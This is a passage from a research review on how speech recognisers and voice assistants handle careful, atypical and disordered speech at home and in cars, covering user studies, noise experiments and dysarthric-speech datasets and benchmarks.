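All three recognisers made more errors on corrections of single words and phrases than on the same words within a sentence, and HTK's error rate rose sharply. Vertanen gave the recognisers only the corrected word or phrase, without the sentence around it. A smart speaker also lacks that context when a user snaps "bedroom!", so a failed correction may have more to do with the missing words than with the careful pronunciation.

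### Newer recognisers

The 2025 and 2026 tests of careful speech described here used artificial voices, which let researchers change one feature at a time. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) describes a synthetic voice that alters vowel length to help non-native listeners distinguish pairs such as "sheep" and "ship". The voice's developers tested Whisper on 72 phrases spoken in several styles. The phrases offered little context for the target words, and Whisper's word error rate on the ordinary voice was 21.4 per cent, compared with a normal rate of 5 to 10 per cent.

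In the ordinary style, 71 per cent of the errors on target words came from confusing such a pair, compared with less than 37 per cent in every other style. But overall error rates across styles were within 3 per cent of one another, both on the target words and on whole phrases. Clearer timing changed the kind of error Whisper made more than the number of errors.

Akti and Waibel (2026), in *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect*, found a larger benefit. Their speech synthesiser has separate controls for vocal effort and precision of articulation. They used it to produce 50 sentences in each of several voices and transcribed them with the medium version of Whisper. WER fell steadily as articulation became more precise. Stretching ordinary speech to the same slower pace barely helped, so slowness alone did not explain the gain. This fits Wormald and Harrington's study, in which a fast but precise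 speaker had the fewest errors.

The researchers then regenerated the sentences in which Whisper had misheard a word, changing how the synthesiser spoke that word. WER on these sentences fell from 17.61 per cent to 9.15 per cent with added stress, 6.81 per cent with clearer articulation and 3.90 per cent with both. The more clearly articulated word was also slower, at 10.5 speech sounds per second instead of 15.8.

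Akti and Waibel selected sentences that Whisper had got wrong, so almost any change to the audio might have fixed some of them. But that does not easily explain why clearer articulation helped more than stress, or why the two together helped most. The use of artificial speech is a greater limitation. The synthesiser can make one word clearer and leave the rest almost unchanged, whereas an irritated person may also shout, sigh or break the command into pieces.

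Shouting may help less than clear articulation. In the same study, moderate increases in vocal effort lowered WER a little, but the highest setting raised it slightly. Akti and Waibel suspect that strongly projected speech is too different from Whisper's training data. Extra effort also brought little benefit when they added noise, but they kept the speech at a fixed level above it. This deliberately excluded an advantage of a real raised voice, such as a driver's in a noisy car, which is also louder relative to the noise. The whispering test described earlier showed that the effect of an unusual delivery depends heavily on the product.

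The old warning therefore probably overstates the danger for a current recogniser given a complete sentence. Neither synthesis study settles this, because neither involved people correcting a real device. A more direct test would be to run a current recogniser on the 1998 German collection, which contains normal and careful versions of the same words from 81 speakers.

Pauses remain a risk even if the recogniser handles careful speech well. In the experiment by Oviatt and colleagues, the pauses in a repeated entry averaged less than 0.3 seconds in total, which would rarely make an assistant stop listening. But some of Vertanen's users left long gaps between all the words, and an endpointer could treat any of those gaps as the end of the command.

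After an error, it seems best to repeat the whole command without long gaps and to pronounce the misheard word precisely. Someone with dysarthria may not be able to do this, and these experiments did not test whether their best attempt at clear speech helps a recogniser or only tires them.

### When the words are right but the meaning is lost

A recogniser can also transcribe every word correctly but lose part of the user's meaning. In "Only text Anna the address", stress on "Anna" means that nobody else should get the message, while stress on "address" means that Anna should get nothing but the address. Both versions have the same transcript, with a WER of zero, so this usual measure of accuracy cannot detect the problem.

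Transcribing a correction loses information in the same way. Suppose an assistant hears "September seven" and the user replies "September eleven", stressing the number with pauses and a drawn-out pronunciation. These show which part to replace, but an ordinary transcript doesn't record them. The assistant could still find the error here by comparing the two dates. The task is harder if the assistant has just turned on the bedside lamp and the user says "not that light". Stress on "that" suggests that the user wants a different light, while stress on "light" may mean that the user wanted something else, such as the fan. The recent conversation sometimes resolves the ambiguity.

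When an assistant passes only plain text to its language-understanding model, the text does not show which words the speaker stressed. A recogniser could mark stressed words in the transcript, or a language model could receive the audio directly, though it may still not use the stress. Training a speech encoder only to produce transcripts does little to preserve stress, because the correct transcript is the same wherever the stress falls.

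Testing whether a model uses stress requires pairs of recordings with identical words and different stress, each with its own correct action. Scoring the recordings one at a time can be misleading, because a model that ignores stress will choose the same action for both recordings in a pair and get one right, scoring 50 per cent. If it has to get both right to earn a point, it scores zero. The test should also include different speakers, because the cues vary, and a model that relied mainly on high pitch could miss emphasis that a speaker marks with pauses.

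Emphasis is harder to recognize in voices changed by illness. A speaker with Parkinson's disease may try to stress a word strongly, but the stress may be barely audible. Dysarthria can also cause pauses and changes in loudness where the speaker intended no emphasis. A voice assistant trained on typical voices to interpret stress could therefore transcribe every word correctly and still carry out the wrong command.

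## Assistants in use at home

At home, an assistant can fail before it transcribes a word, for instance by not waking, or after it transcribes every word correctly. Tests on complete recordings don't detect either kind of failure. The assistant's logs also omit many of these failures, and they don't show how the user reacted.

### A month in fifteen homes

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put an Amazon Echo Dot in each of 15 homes for four weeks. The 19 participants were aged 66 to 94. Eleven lived alone, eight of them in assisted or independent living, and the rest were couples in their own homes.

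The researchers built a recorder with a light sensor and placed it beside the Echo. It started when the Echo's blue ring lit up and stopped ten seconds after the ring went dark, so it also recorded what people said after an error. The researchers then matched the recordings with Amazon's logs. The recorder would have missed any "Alexa" that failed to light up an idle device, so the study probably undercounts missed wake words.

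Mahmood and colleagues identified 2,552 exchanges, each consisting of a request and its response, and found errors in 632, or about one in four.

| What went wrong | Errors | Solved at the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| User said the wrong wake word, such as "Alexis" | 49 | 31% |
| User left the request unfinished | 23 | 57% |
| Alexa did not pick up the request | 69 | 36% |
| Alexa picked up only part of the request | 29 | 28% |
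| Alexa transcribed the words wrongly | 40 | 35% |
| Alexa woke by mistake | 15 | 7% |
| Alexa interrupted the user | 1 | 100% |
| Words right, but Alexa misjudged the intent | 204 | 27% |
| Words right, but Alexa could not fulfil the request | 130 | 11% |
| Words right, but Alexa did not respond | 57 | 18% |
| Words right, but a technical fault occurred | 15 | 27% |

Only 40 of the errors, about 6 per cent, were wrong transcriptions, which WER is designed to measure. In 406 cases, Alexa transcribed the words correctly but still failed. This often happened with reminders. Of 88 errors involving reminders, 69 happened when someone was trying to stop one that was ringing. People tended to say "Thank you" or "I got it", but Alexa required a command such as "Stop" or "Cancel".

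Alexa picked up only part of a request 29 times, even though the researchers had switched on a setting that gives users longer to finish.

### What happened after each retry

If someone repeats a failed request three times without success, the recordings contain four errors but only one problem. By this count, the 632 errors came from 346 problems. The table shows these problems from the first failure onward. The last row combines all later retries and is derived from the published totals.

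| Stage | Problems | Solved | Given up | Tried again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 346 | – | 108 | 238 |
| First retry | 238 | 107 | 43 | 88 |
| Second retry | 88 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Third and later retries | 44 | 27 | 17 | – |

People solved 160 of the problems, or 46 per cent, and gave up on the other 186. The first retry worked 45 per cent of the time but the second only 30 per cent, probably because the easier problems had already been solved. A few people kept trying after the third retry, making another 76 attempts on at most 29 remaining problems.

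Users most often responded to an error by repeating the request. Alexa began the recovery in only 29 of the 632 cases (less than 5 per cent), typically by asking for a missing detail. These attempts succeeded more often than those users began, perhaps partly because incomplete requests were among the easiest to fix.

Practice did not noticeably help. The error rate stayed between 20 and 30 per cent in all four weeks, and people did not get better at recovering from errors.

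### What carries over to disordered speech

Mahmood and colleagues did not select participants for speech disorders, so their count of listening errors can't stand in for that of someone with dysarthria. The errors that occurred after correct transcription are more relevant, because they would affect any user making the same requests. A rough model separates the two:

P(success) = P(heard correctly) × P(handled correctly | heard correctly)

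In this study, Alexa recognised about 91 per cent of requests correctly and responded successfully to 83 per cent of those, for an overall success rate of 75 per cent. If it recognised only 60 per cent of a person's requests correctly, the overall rate would fall to about 50 per cent. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 83 per cent. The model is based on the assumptions that people with and without speech disorders make similar requests and that every recognition error makes the request fail.

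Retrying a command would probably help people with dysarthria less than it helps other users. A second attempt may avoid a passing noise, but it will usually contain the same slurred consonants, and repeating a command can be tiring for someone with weak breath support.

Assistants built on language models should do better at the second stage. Halfway through the study, Mahmood and colleagues gave participants access to ChatGPT through the Echo. People in only four homes used it, partly because using it meant opening a separate feature. Errors occurred in 20 of their 64 exchanges (31 per cent), compared with 43 per cent of ordinary information requests to Alexa. Most came from listening, transcription, or opening and closing the feature. In three cases the Echo caught only part of a request, often because the person took longer to put it into words, and nobody tried again. One participant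 said, "I think I wasn't thinking fast enough."

### People with Parkinson's disease

The largest survey of people with Parkinson's disease who use assistants dates from spring 2019. *Attitudes Toward the Use of Voice-Assisted Technologies Among People With Parkinson Disease* (Duffy et al., 2021) reports answers from 290 people in the United Kingdom. Of the 166 who used an assistant, 92 said it worked always or most of the time, and five said it never worked. Seventy-five of them (45 per cent) often, usually or always had to repeat themselves.

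Among these users, 39 said the assistant asked them to repeat themselves less than it had at first. Their speech may have become clearer, but they may also have learned which commands work, or the recogniser may have improved. Eighteen people had felt more confident about their speech since they began using an assistant, and 11 had felt less confident. Duffy and colleagues point out that the disease itself could explain the loss of confidence.

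*Exploring the Perceptions of Voice-Assisted Technology* (Mills, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups held in Belfast in late 2024 with eight people with Parkinson's disease and seven carers. One man said that when he paused in a longer sentence, the device started answering before he had finished. Another, who asked for a Mozart overture and got a pop song, tried shouting and finally succeeded by speaking slowly. Without useful feedback, users also could not tell what the device had heard, so they did not know what to change.

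These problems persisted in 2026. Mills, Kernohan and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties*, brought together patients, carers, therapists and designers to work on solutions. Their starting list of barriers included repetition, devices that time out, and uncertainty about what a smart speaker can do.

### Down syndrome, ALS and aphasia

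*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one Italian-speaking woman with Down syndrome who used an Echo at home for nine months. She initially called it "Alessa", and became more confident once she realised she did not need to pronounce the name perfectly. About half of her two-word commands failed, while 59 per cent of her full sentences succeeded completely. Command length otherwise made almost no difference.

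Some of her difficulties had little to do with pronunciation. "Stop" was not part of her everyday vocabulary, but she could usually stop the music with "basta". The notification feature required a specific word she did not normally use, and those commands kept failing. She also liked loud music, which sometimes drowned out her request to turn it off.

The share of commands she repeated after a failure fell from about 20 per cent to below 10 per cent. Her commands also became more successful over the same period, which suggests that her interactions with the device were improving rather than that she was giving up sooner. The older adults in the four-week study showed no such improvement. Some learning may take longer than a month, though one person's experience over nine months isn't enough to establish this.

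Larger studies of people with Down syndrome are needed. In their review *Conversational Voice User Interfaces*, Cibrian, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found that most speech collections for this group contain few speakers. Senette adds that there is hardly any evidence on how well Alexa+ and other assistants built on language models work for people with Down syndrome. Alexa treated most of this woman's follow-up questions as new requests, a problem the newer assistants are designed to solve.

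There seems to be no comparable study of an assistant in the home for people with ALS. The review *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* screened hundreds of papers and included five. The one on ALS, the study by Gutz and colleagues mentioned earlier, tested a Google recogniser as a way to assess speech, not as a household device. The review looked for effects on users' speech and excluded studies of assistants as household controls, so its five papers are not all the research on home use.

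The same review excluded aphasia. The closest evidence comes from *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), an interview study about communication aids for people with aphasia. One participant was embarrassed to keep people waiting for an answer. Another said that when she could not find a word, her husband suggested one, asking, for example, "Do you mean chicken?" An assistant could do the same, but in the study of older adults, Alexa seldom began a recovery.

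### Voice disorders in the wider population

Hoarse and strained voices are far more common than any of these conditions. In *Prevalence of Voice Disorders in the United States* (2023), 20.6 per cent of 1,522 adults reported having had a voice disorder at some point. The study also gives a figure of 12.6 per cent for current disorders, which is about 190 people if it refers to everyone surveyed, or about 40 if it refers only to those who had ever had a disorder.

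People who used voice assistants were more likely to have had a voice disorder, and the study lists assistant use as a risk factor. But a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first, and someone's only episode of laryngitis may have happened years before they bought a smart speaker. Occupation could also explain the link, because voice disorders were more common among employed people, especially teachers and singers, and these groups may use more or less technology than others. Some people may have started using an assistant because illness had made typing difficult. To test whether talking to assistants harms the voice, researchers would need to follow people with healthy voices over time and compare heavy users with similar people who rarely use them.

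In the 2025 survey *Assessing the Handicapping Impact of Voice Disorders on Human and Automated Communications*, patients had more trouble with automated voice systems than healthy people did, but they did not use the systems significantly less, and their attitudes to them did not differ significantly. The 24 patients with neurological disorders rated their speech as a greater handicap than the 32 with other voice disorders did. Both groups also had more difficulty with unfamiliar people.

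Patients may put up with the errors because the systems are still useful. If respondents were also thinking of telephone menus, they may have had little choice about using them. The groups were small, so the survey could also have missed a moderate difference in use.

### What a failure costs

Failed requests can have more serious consequences when they concern medicines rather than music. One woman in the study by Mahmood and colleagues relied on Alexa to remind her to take a daily dose. When she said "I took my medicine", Alexa replied that it didn't know that. It also failed to understand when she asked whether she had taken her medicine that day. After such an exchange, a person with a poor memory could miss a dose or take it twice. More than half of the participants' 43 health questions also led to errors.

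Reminders can work very well when they do not depend on recognising the user's speech. The woman with Down syndrome took her medicine after all 270 of Alexa's reminders. Her caregiver estimated that she had previously taken it about half the time when a person reminded her.

Failures also matter more when the alternative to speech is difficult. One carer in the Belfast groups thought voice calling would help her husband, whose tremor stopped him using his phone. Another couple used their assistant to turn off the landing lights because a heavy picture covered the switch.

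### The people missing from the data

People may stop using an assistant that does not understand them. They then disappear from its logs, which can make the assistant look better than it is. Suppose 100 people buy an assistant. It understands 60 of them 95 per cent of the time and the other 40 half the time, so the average success rate is 77 per cent. If 30 of those 40 people stop using it, the average for the remaining 70 rises to about 89 per cent, although the assistant has not improved. A company that trained its next recogniser on the remaining users' recordings would also have fewer examples of the voices that the current one handles worst.

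Surveys can miss the same people. Duffy and colleagues asked only current users how well their assistant worked. This left out 85 people without a device, some of whom may have given one up, and 39 owners who had never used theirs. Five people said the assistant never worked, about 2 per cent of all 205 owners. If it would also have failed for all 39 non-users, the figure would be 21 per cent. The true figure is probably well below that, because many owners had simply received the assistant with a phone or another device and may never have wanted it. Parkinson's UK also recruited the respondents by email, which favours people who are comfortable with technology.

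The Belfast focus groups likewise admitted only people with mild to moderate speech difficulties who had used an assistant. Studies that recruit people regardless of use can include some of those this requirement excludes. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), nine of 20 participants had an assistant at home, and two of the nine did not speak to it. Keeping a device is also weak evidence that it works. Twelve of the 15 households in the month-long study kept the Echo, but they had received it as payment for taking part.

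A person can also stop using an assistant while others in the household keep using it. Mills and colleagues quote a carer whose husband speaks too quietly for the device. He repeats the command, gets frustrated and says to her, "tell that thing to do it." If she succeeds, the log shows a correctly recognised command but not that he has given up.

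## Assistants in cars

A voice that is too quiet for a smart speaker at home has to be picked out from even more noise in a car. *AISHELL-5* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists wind, engine and tyre noise, the stereo, the air conditioning, nearby vehicles and passengers who talk over one another. The microphone, typically near the driver's sun visor or in the overhead console, is also further from the mouth than a hand-held phone's.

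### The signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers describe how far speech stands out from noise with the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

P is the power of each sound at the microphone. If a driver's voice arrives at 66 dB and the cabin noise at 60 dB, the ratio is 6 dB, so the speech has about four times the power of the noise. If someone with Parkinson's disease speaks 6 dB more quietly from the same seat, the ratio is 0 dB, and speech and noise are equally strong. If faster driving adds 6 dB of noise, the ratio would fall to 0 dB for the first speaker and −6 dB for the second.

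The kind of noise matters as much as the signal-to-noise ratio. When the developers of *Oído* (2026), a recogniser small enough to run on a five-dollar chip, mixed car noise into read speech at 5 dB, its WER rose by less than 0.3 points. Cafeteria noise, which contains other people's voices, raised it by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Engine and road noise is mostly low-pitched and steady, so it leaves many consonants audible. A talkative passenger or a radio presenter may therefore cause more errors than road noise.

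Car noise still causes recognition errors when it is loud enough. Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, recorded noise in three cars at idle, at 60 km/h and at 120 km/h. They added it to 20 sentences, simulated 113 types of microphone, and transcribed the results with the smallest version of Whisper. Errors rose with the noise level, but the microphone's frequency range and resonances made no detectable difference. The sentences are a standard set that may have been in Whisper's training data, which could have hidden a small effect.

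### Error rates on in-car recordings

The largest public tests use Mandarin conversation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *ICMC-ASR*, describe a contest using more than 100 hours of recordings from a hybrid car with a microphone at each of four seats. The organisers varied the speed, road, windows, air conditioning and music to produce 60 driving scenarios. When teams knew who spoke when, the best character error rate (CER) was 13.2 per cent. When their systems had to work out who spoke when, the best score was 21.5 per cent, on a version of CER that also counts words credited to the wrong person as errors. The organisers' baseline system scored 26.2 and 72.9 per cent respectively.

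Dai and colleagues later released a corrected version of the same collection and tested several existing recognisers on it, again supplying the speaker timings. Without fine-tuning, Paraformer had a CER of 20.2 per cent, SenseVoice 24.6, Qwen2-Audio 29.9 and the small version of Whisper 50.7. Fine-tuning Paraformer on the car recordings reduced its CER to 16.7 per cent.

Free conversation between two to four people is much harder to recognise than a command to the car. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *NIM4-ASR* that a recogniser from the carmaker NIO had a character error rate of 1.9 per cent on Mandarin commands such as changes to vehicle settings. Six open models had error rates of 4.2 to 8.8 per cent on the same commands. On place names in four cities, NIO's model had error rates of 3.8 to 4.9 per cent, and the others 7.1 to 17.9 per cent. Xie and colleagues attribute much of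 the advantage to training on similar material. Recruited speakers recorded the test phrases, and the paper doesn't mention recording in moving cars, so the scores are better evidence of how well the models recognise vocabulary than of how well they handle noise.

None of these three papers gives separate results for people with speech disorders, so the papers' error rates cannot simply be scaled up to estimate how accurately an in-car assistant would recognize the speech of a driver with dysarthria or a hoarse passenger.

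### The Lombard effect

Noise masks speech and also changes how people speak. In noisy places, people speak louder and at a higher pitch, lengthen their vowels and shift the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. This Lombard effect is largely involuntary, unlike the deliberate emphasis people use to correct a device. Most noise tests don't capture it because researchers add the noise to speech recorded in a quiet room.

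Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, separated the effect of noise in the recording from the effect of how people speak in noise. They used recordings of 54 people reading six-word commands, first normally and then with 80 dB of noise in their headphones. The recordings didn't contain this noise, so the researchers could add babble afterwards at any level. They tested normal speech, Lombard speech at its natural loudness, and Lombard speech turned down to match the normal speech. Since the matched recordings had the same noise ratio, any difference between them must come from the way people spoke.

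The result depended on how the recogniser was trained. With models trained on normal speech at a single noise level, it made more errors on Lombard speech than on normal speech at signal-to-noise ratios between −9 and 6 dB. Turning the Lombard speech down removed most of the difference, so the unfamiliar level caused more of the extra errors than the altered voice did.

A model trained on normal speech at many noise levels made fewer errors on Lombard speech than on normal speech from −15 to −6 dB, even after the researchers had turned the Lombard speech down, but more in lighter noise. Training on Lombard speech helped at every noise level, even in fairly small amounts. In a version that also used video of the speaker's lips, adding one Lombard recording for every four normal ones closed half the gap to a model trained entirely on Lombard speech. *Deep Speech* (2014), a paper on an early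 neural recogniser, had already used the headphone method to collect training data.

These models were small and had a tiny vocabulary, but later work with Whisper also suggests that an altered voice can help recognition. Akti and Waibel added restaurant babble, overlapping speech or white noise to artificial voices, and clearer articulation reduced errors in all three. At 1 dB, the heaviest noise they tried, combining clear articulation with greater vocal effort reduced errors most, particularly in restaurant babble.

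Outside such matched tests, a raised voice is also louder relative to the noise, but someone with weak breath support may not be able to raise theirs by much. The gap in recognition accuracy between them and other speakers could therefore be wider on a motorway than at home. Neither study included anyone with a voice disorder, so neither could test this.

### Parkinson's disease and background noise

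The nearest evidence on impaired voices comes from a study that used babble rather than car noise. In *Automatic Assessment of Intelligibility in Noise in Parkinson Disease*, Moya-Galé, Walsh and Goudarzi (2022) recruited 20 people with Parkinson's disease and mild to moderate dysarthria, and 20 healthy people of similar age. Each read 25 short sentences in a quiet room at home, into a phone held 8 cm from the mouth. Software then mixed in the voices of ten other talkers at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB. Google's cloud recogniser and three human listeners per speaker transcribed every sentence.

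The researchers counted a sentence as a success if the recogniser got at least as many words right as the listeners did on average. The recogniser succeeded on about 80 per cent of sentences. The estimates were 78 per cent for people with Parkinson's disease and 82 per cent for the healthy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each extra word in a sentence lowered the success rate by about three points.

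This does not mean the recogniser understood both groups equally well. Listeners also find dysarthric speech harder in noise, and a sentence still counted as a success if the recogniser and the listeners did equally badly on it. The gap between the two groups' typical accuracy scores was wider for the recogniser than for the listeners.

The design also removed the main difficulty a quiet speaker would have in a car. Most of the patients complained that their voices had become softer, but the software set the babble 6 dB below each person's speech, so quieter speakers got quieter noise. In a real cabin the noise stays the same whoever is speaking, and someone 6 dB quieter than average would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB instead of 6 dB.

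An earlier pilot suggests this would matter. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Noise for Parkinson's Disease* (Goudarzi and Moya-Galé, 2021) tested the same Google service at several signal-to-noise ratios with five patients and five healthy people. In quiet, it got 96 per cent of the patients' words right and 100 per cent of the healthy group's. Accuracy began to fall at 10 dB and dropped more clearly at 5 dB.

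The researchers also gave the recogniser a list of words to expect, which improved its accuracy considerably at 0 dB. The two groups differed significantly only at that level and only with the list. Without the list, the recogniser may have done too badly on everyone for a difference to show. The pilot could also have missed real differences at the other levels, since each group had only five people, who read five sentences each.

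A car could supply a similar list from the driver's contacts, nearby places and its own commands. NIO's system searches a database of millions of place names for words that sound like those just spoken and passes the matches to its language model. In one city, this raised the share of place names it recognised correctly from 82.6 to 88.1 per cent. But the speech sounds must match exactly, so the search may find fewer of the right names when the speaker's consonants are imprecise.

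### Separating voices with several microphones

A voice reaches each microphone in a car at a slightly different time and strength. A beamformer uses those differences to combine the signals in a way that keeps the target voice undistorted and weakens sounds from elsewhere. In *CabinSep*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined a beamformer with a neural network that estimates which parts of the sound are speech. They tested it on recordings from an electric car with one microphone for each of four seating zones. The table shows the CER in per cent for two recognisers.

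| Processing before recognition | WeNet, parked | WeNet, moving | SenseVoice, parked | SenseVoice, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 | 20.8 |
| FasNet-TAC, an older neural network | 26.5 | 44.6 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| CabinSep without its beamformer | 26.6 | 42.6 | 14.8 | 23.5 |
| CabinSep, largest version | 15.7 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 13.3 |

On unprocessed audio, both recognisers did worse in the parked car than in the moving one, probably because more people were talking at once in the parked-car recordings. All the methods helped there. In the moving car, neural separation alone left WeNet's errors about the same or slightly higher and increased SenseVoice's. Han and colleagues attribute this to distortion, which such networks introduce in complicated noise and the beamformer largely avoids.

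Separation can also assign speech to the wrong seat. When passengers leaned towards a neighbouring zone, CabinSep identified the correct zone only 60 per cent of the time. Training with measurements of how sound travels in a real cabin raised this to 95 per cent, which would matter for someone who cannot sit upright. *LSZone* (2025), a system for six zones, adds the false intrusion rate, the share of clips from silent seats in which the recogniser outputs words. Its simulated passengers differed in loudness by at most 6 dB. The difference between a faint speaker and a loud neighbour could easily be larger, and the neighbour's voice might then dominate both microphones.

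### Noise removal can make recognition worse

Removing noise from a recording before recognition can also remove details that a recogniser needs. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested a widely used noise-removal model with four recognisers on 500 mock medical consultations. Noise removal increased errors for every recogniser in all ten conditions, one without added noise and nine with it. With hospital background noise at 10 dB, it raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent and that of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 from 7.3 to 12.3 per cent. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) describes the same pattern with a newer audio-separation model, which made noisy Bengali and English recordings cleaner but Whisper's transcripts worse.

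A poor result with one general-purpose filter shows that sound quality is a bad predictor of recognition accuracy. It does not mean that every in-car system will perform poorly, because carmakers can train the noise removal and the recogniser together.

Noise removal may work less well on impaired speech than on typical speech. Hou, Jukić and Kodrasi (2025), in *Generalizability of Predictive and Generative Speech Enhancement Models to Pathological Speakers*, trained noise-removal models on typical Spanish speech and tested them on 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 without. The noise came from buses, cafés and streets. One model improved the ratio of clean speech to noise and distortion by 4.2 dB for the healthy speakers and 2.8 dB for the patients. Further training on a small collection that included patients raised the gains to 9.0 and 8.3 dB, so the training data accounted for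 much of the problem.

Hou and colleagues measured sound quality rather than recognition errors, and Chondhekar and colleagues did not test impaired voices. A noise filter could plausibly also remove the hiss of a breathy voice, but neither study tested that. *NasoVoce* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty by picking up quiet speech with a device worn on the nose, much closer to the source than a sun-visor microphone.

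Training the recogniser on noisy speech avoids the risk of a separate filter. NIO's engineers added babble, vehicle noise or music to a fifth of their clean training samples. The signal-to-noise ratios averaged 10 dB with a standard deviation of 5, so the noise would have been at least as loud as the speech (0 dB or below) in only about 2 per cent of those noisy samples. Adding recordings of faint voices in loud cabins would train the recogniser for the conditions that people with weak voices are most likely to face.

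A push-to-talk button on the steering wheel should help because the driver doesn't have to say a wake word. But it leaves the ratio of speech to noise unchanged, and someone with a tremor may find it hard to use.

### Errors while driving

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a driver might spend repeating a command, and the driver may look at the screen to see what went wrong. CER and WER do not measure the effect on driving, and the in-car studies described here measured only the sound or the transcript. To measure it, researchers would need to introduce recognition errors at a known rate in a driving simulator and record glances, lane position and the time taken to finish each task.

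Xie and colleagues warn that text invented by a recogniser can trigger unintended actions in a car. *From Intent to Action* (2026) tests whether language models correctly decide which spoken requests a vehicle should carry out, but it assumes that the transcript and the speaker's identity are correct. For a driver with slurred speech, the transcript may be the part most likely to be wrong.

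## Shared test sets and training on many atypical speakers

Training recognisers on atypical speech can reduce errors, just as carmakers reduce them partly by training on speech recorded in cars. But the training needs recordings from many people, because two speakers with the same diagnosis may sound quite different. Until recently, most researchers had recordings of only a few speakers.

### From a few speakers to more than a thousand

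TORGO has eight speakers with dysarthria, and the 22-hour UA-Speech collection has 15 or 16, depending on the source. Both consist mostly of single words. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Self-Training Approach for Whisper to Enhance Long Dysarthric Speech Recognition* that such material limited researchers to recognising commands and adapting systems to speakers whose recordings they already had. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) likewise describes the two collections as too small and too uniform for building a recogniser that works for any speaker.

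Google's Project Euphonia collected far more data. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 speakers and more than 1.5 million utterances in five languages. But Google has never released the recordings, so other researchers can't train on them or use them to check results.

The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) shares its recordings with researchers and companies that sign an agreement. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund the project. Participants have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or the after-effects of a stroke. They record commands for a digital assistant, sentences from novels and answers to questions. The project has not recruited a group of people whose only problem is a hoarse or strained voice.

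CANDOR, a catalogue of 61 speech collections in 17 languages, shows how much the field now depends on SAP. Of the catalogue's 2,057 speakers with dysarthria, 1,236 come from SAP. The 14 other languages with any dysarthric speakers have 732 between them. Qwen3-ASR, a current multilingual recogniser, does not support six of those languages, including Slovak, Tamil and Swahili.

### Keeping test speakers out of training

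If the same person's recordings are in both the training data and the test, the recogniser can learn how that person says "s", along with the sound of their microphone and room. The test then measures how well the recogniser works for people who have already supplied recordings, which someone who buys a smart speaker usually hasn't done.

Researchers therefore divide a collection by speaker, not by recording. They can easily make mistakes when combining collections, because two collections may use the same label for different people. Muller and colleagues run an automatic check before every training run, and it once caught an overlap that affected dozens of speakers.

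A small collection is hard to divide by speaker because the result depends heavily on which speakers are in the test set. Muller and colleagues tested a Mandarin recogniser on 7,492 real recordings and measured a character error rate (CER) of 33.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 60 per cent. The recordings came from only seven people, one of whom supplied nearly three-quarters of them. Thousands more recordings of the same seven people would hardly have narrowed the interval.

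### The 2025 challenge

SAP's first challenge gave competing teams a common test with enough speakers to be informative. It used 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The organisers assigned 369 people to training, 55 to development (for comparing versions of a system) and 50 to each of two hidden tests. SAP had at first recruited only people with Parkinson's disease, and they supplied about three-quarters of the speech.

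Teams uploaded their models to be run by the organisers on a private server, and never received the test recordings. Scores on the first test set appeared on a public leaderboard during the competition, while scores on the second decided the ranking and stayed hidden until the end. The organisers also removed every test recording whose sentence appeared in the training data, which cut the second test set from 17,752 recordings to 8,043.

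As mentioned in the first section, the organisers capped the WER and scored each output against two transcripts. Zheng and colleagues define the score for utterance i as:

WER(i) = min(1, min_j (S(i, j) + D(i, j) + I(i, j)) / N(i, j))

Here j selects the transcript with the speaker's hesitations and self-corrections or the one without them. Suppose a person says "turn off the, the bedroom light" and the recogniser outputs "turn off the bedroom light". It has missed one word in six against the first transcript but made no mistakes against the second, so the score is zero. With Whisper, about 12 per cent of recordings scored better against the transcript without hesitations, 3 per cent scored better against the other, and the rest scored the same on both.

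The organisers also measured how much of the meaning survived. Six people rated how well they could understand the speaker's meaning from a recogniser's output, and the organisers fitted a formula to their ratings:

meaning score = 0.40 · entailment + 0.28 · similarity + 0.32 · sound

Entailment is a language model's estimate of whether the speech recognizer's output preserves the logical content of the correct transcript. Similarity compares vectors that represent the meanings of the two texts, and sound compares their pronunciations.

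Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the transcript with more word errors has the better meaning score. The speaker asked "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", with a WER of 20 per cent and a meaning score of 42. Another transcribed it as "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40 per cent and a meaning score of 90. An assistant could answer the speaker's question from the second transcript but not from the first.

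Such disagreements mostly averaged out. Across 29 of the best systems, the correlation between WER and the meaning score was −0.96, so either measure would have ranked the teams in nearly the same order. The meaning score may be too lenient for a voice assistant. "Turn on the bedroom light" sounds much like "turn off the bedroom light" and is about the same things, so a transcript that reversed the command could lose most of its entailment points but keep many of the others.

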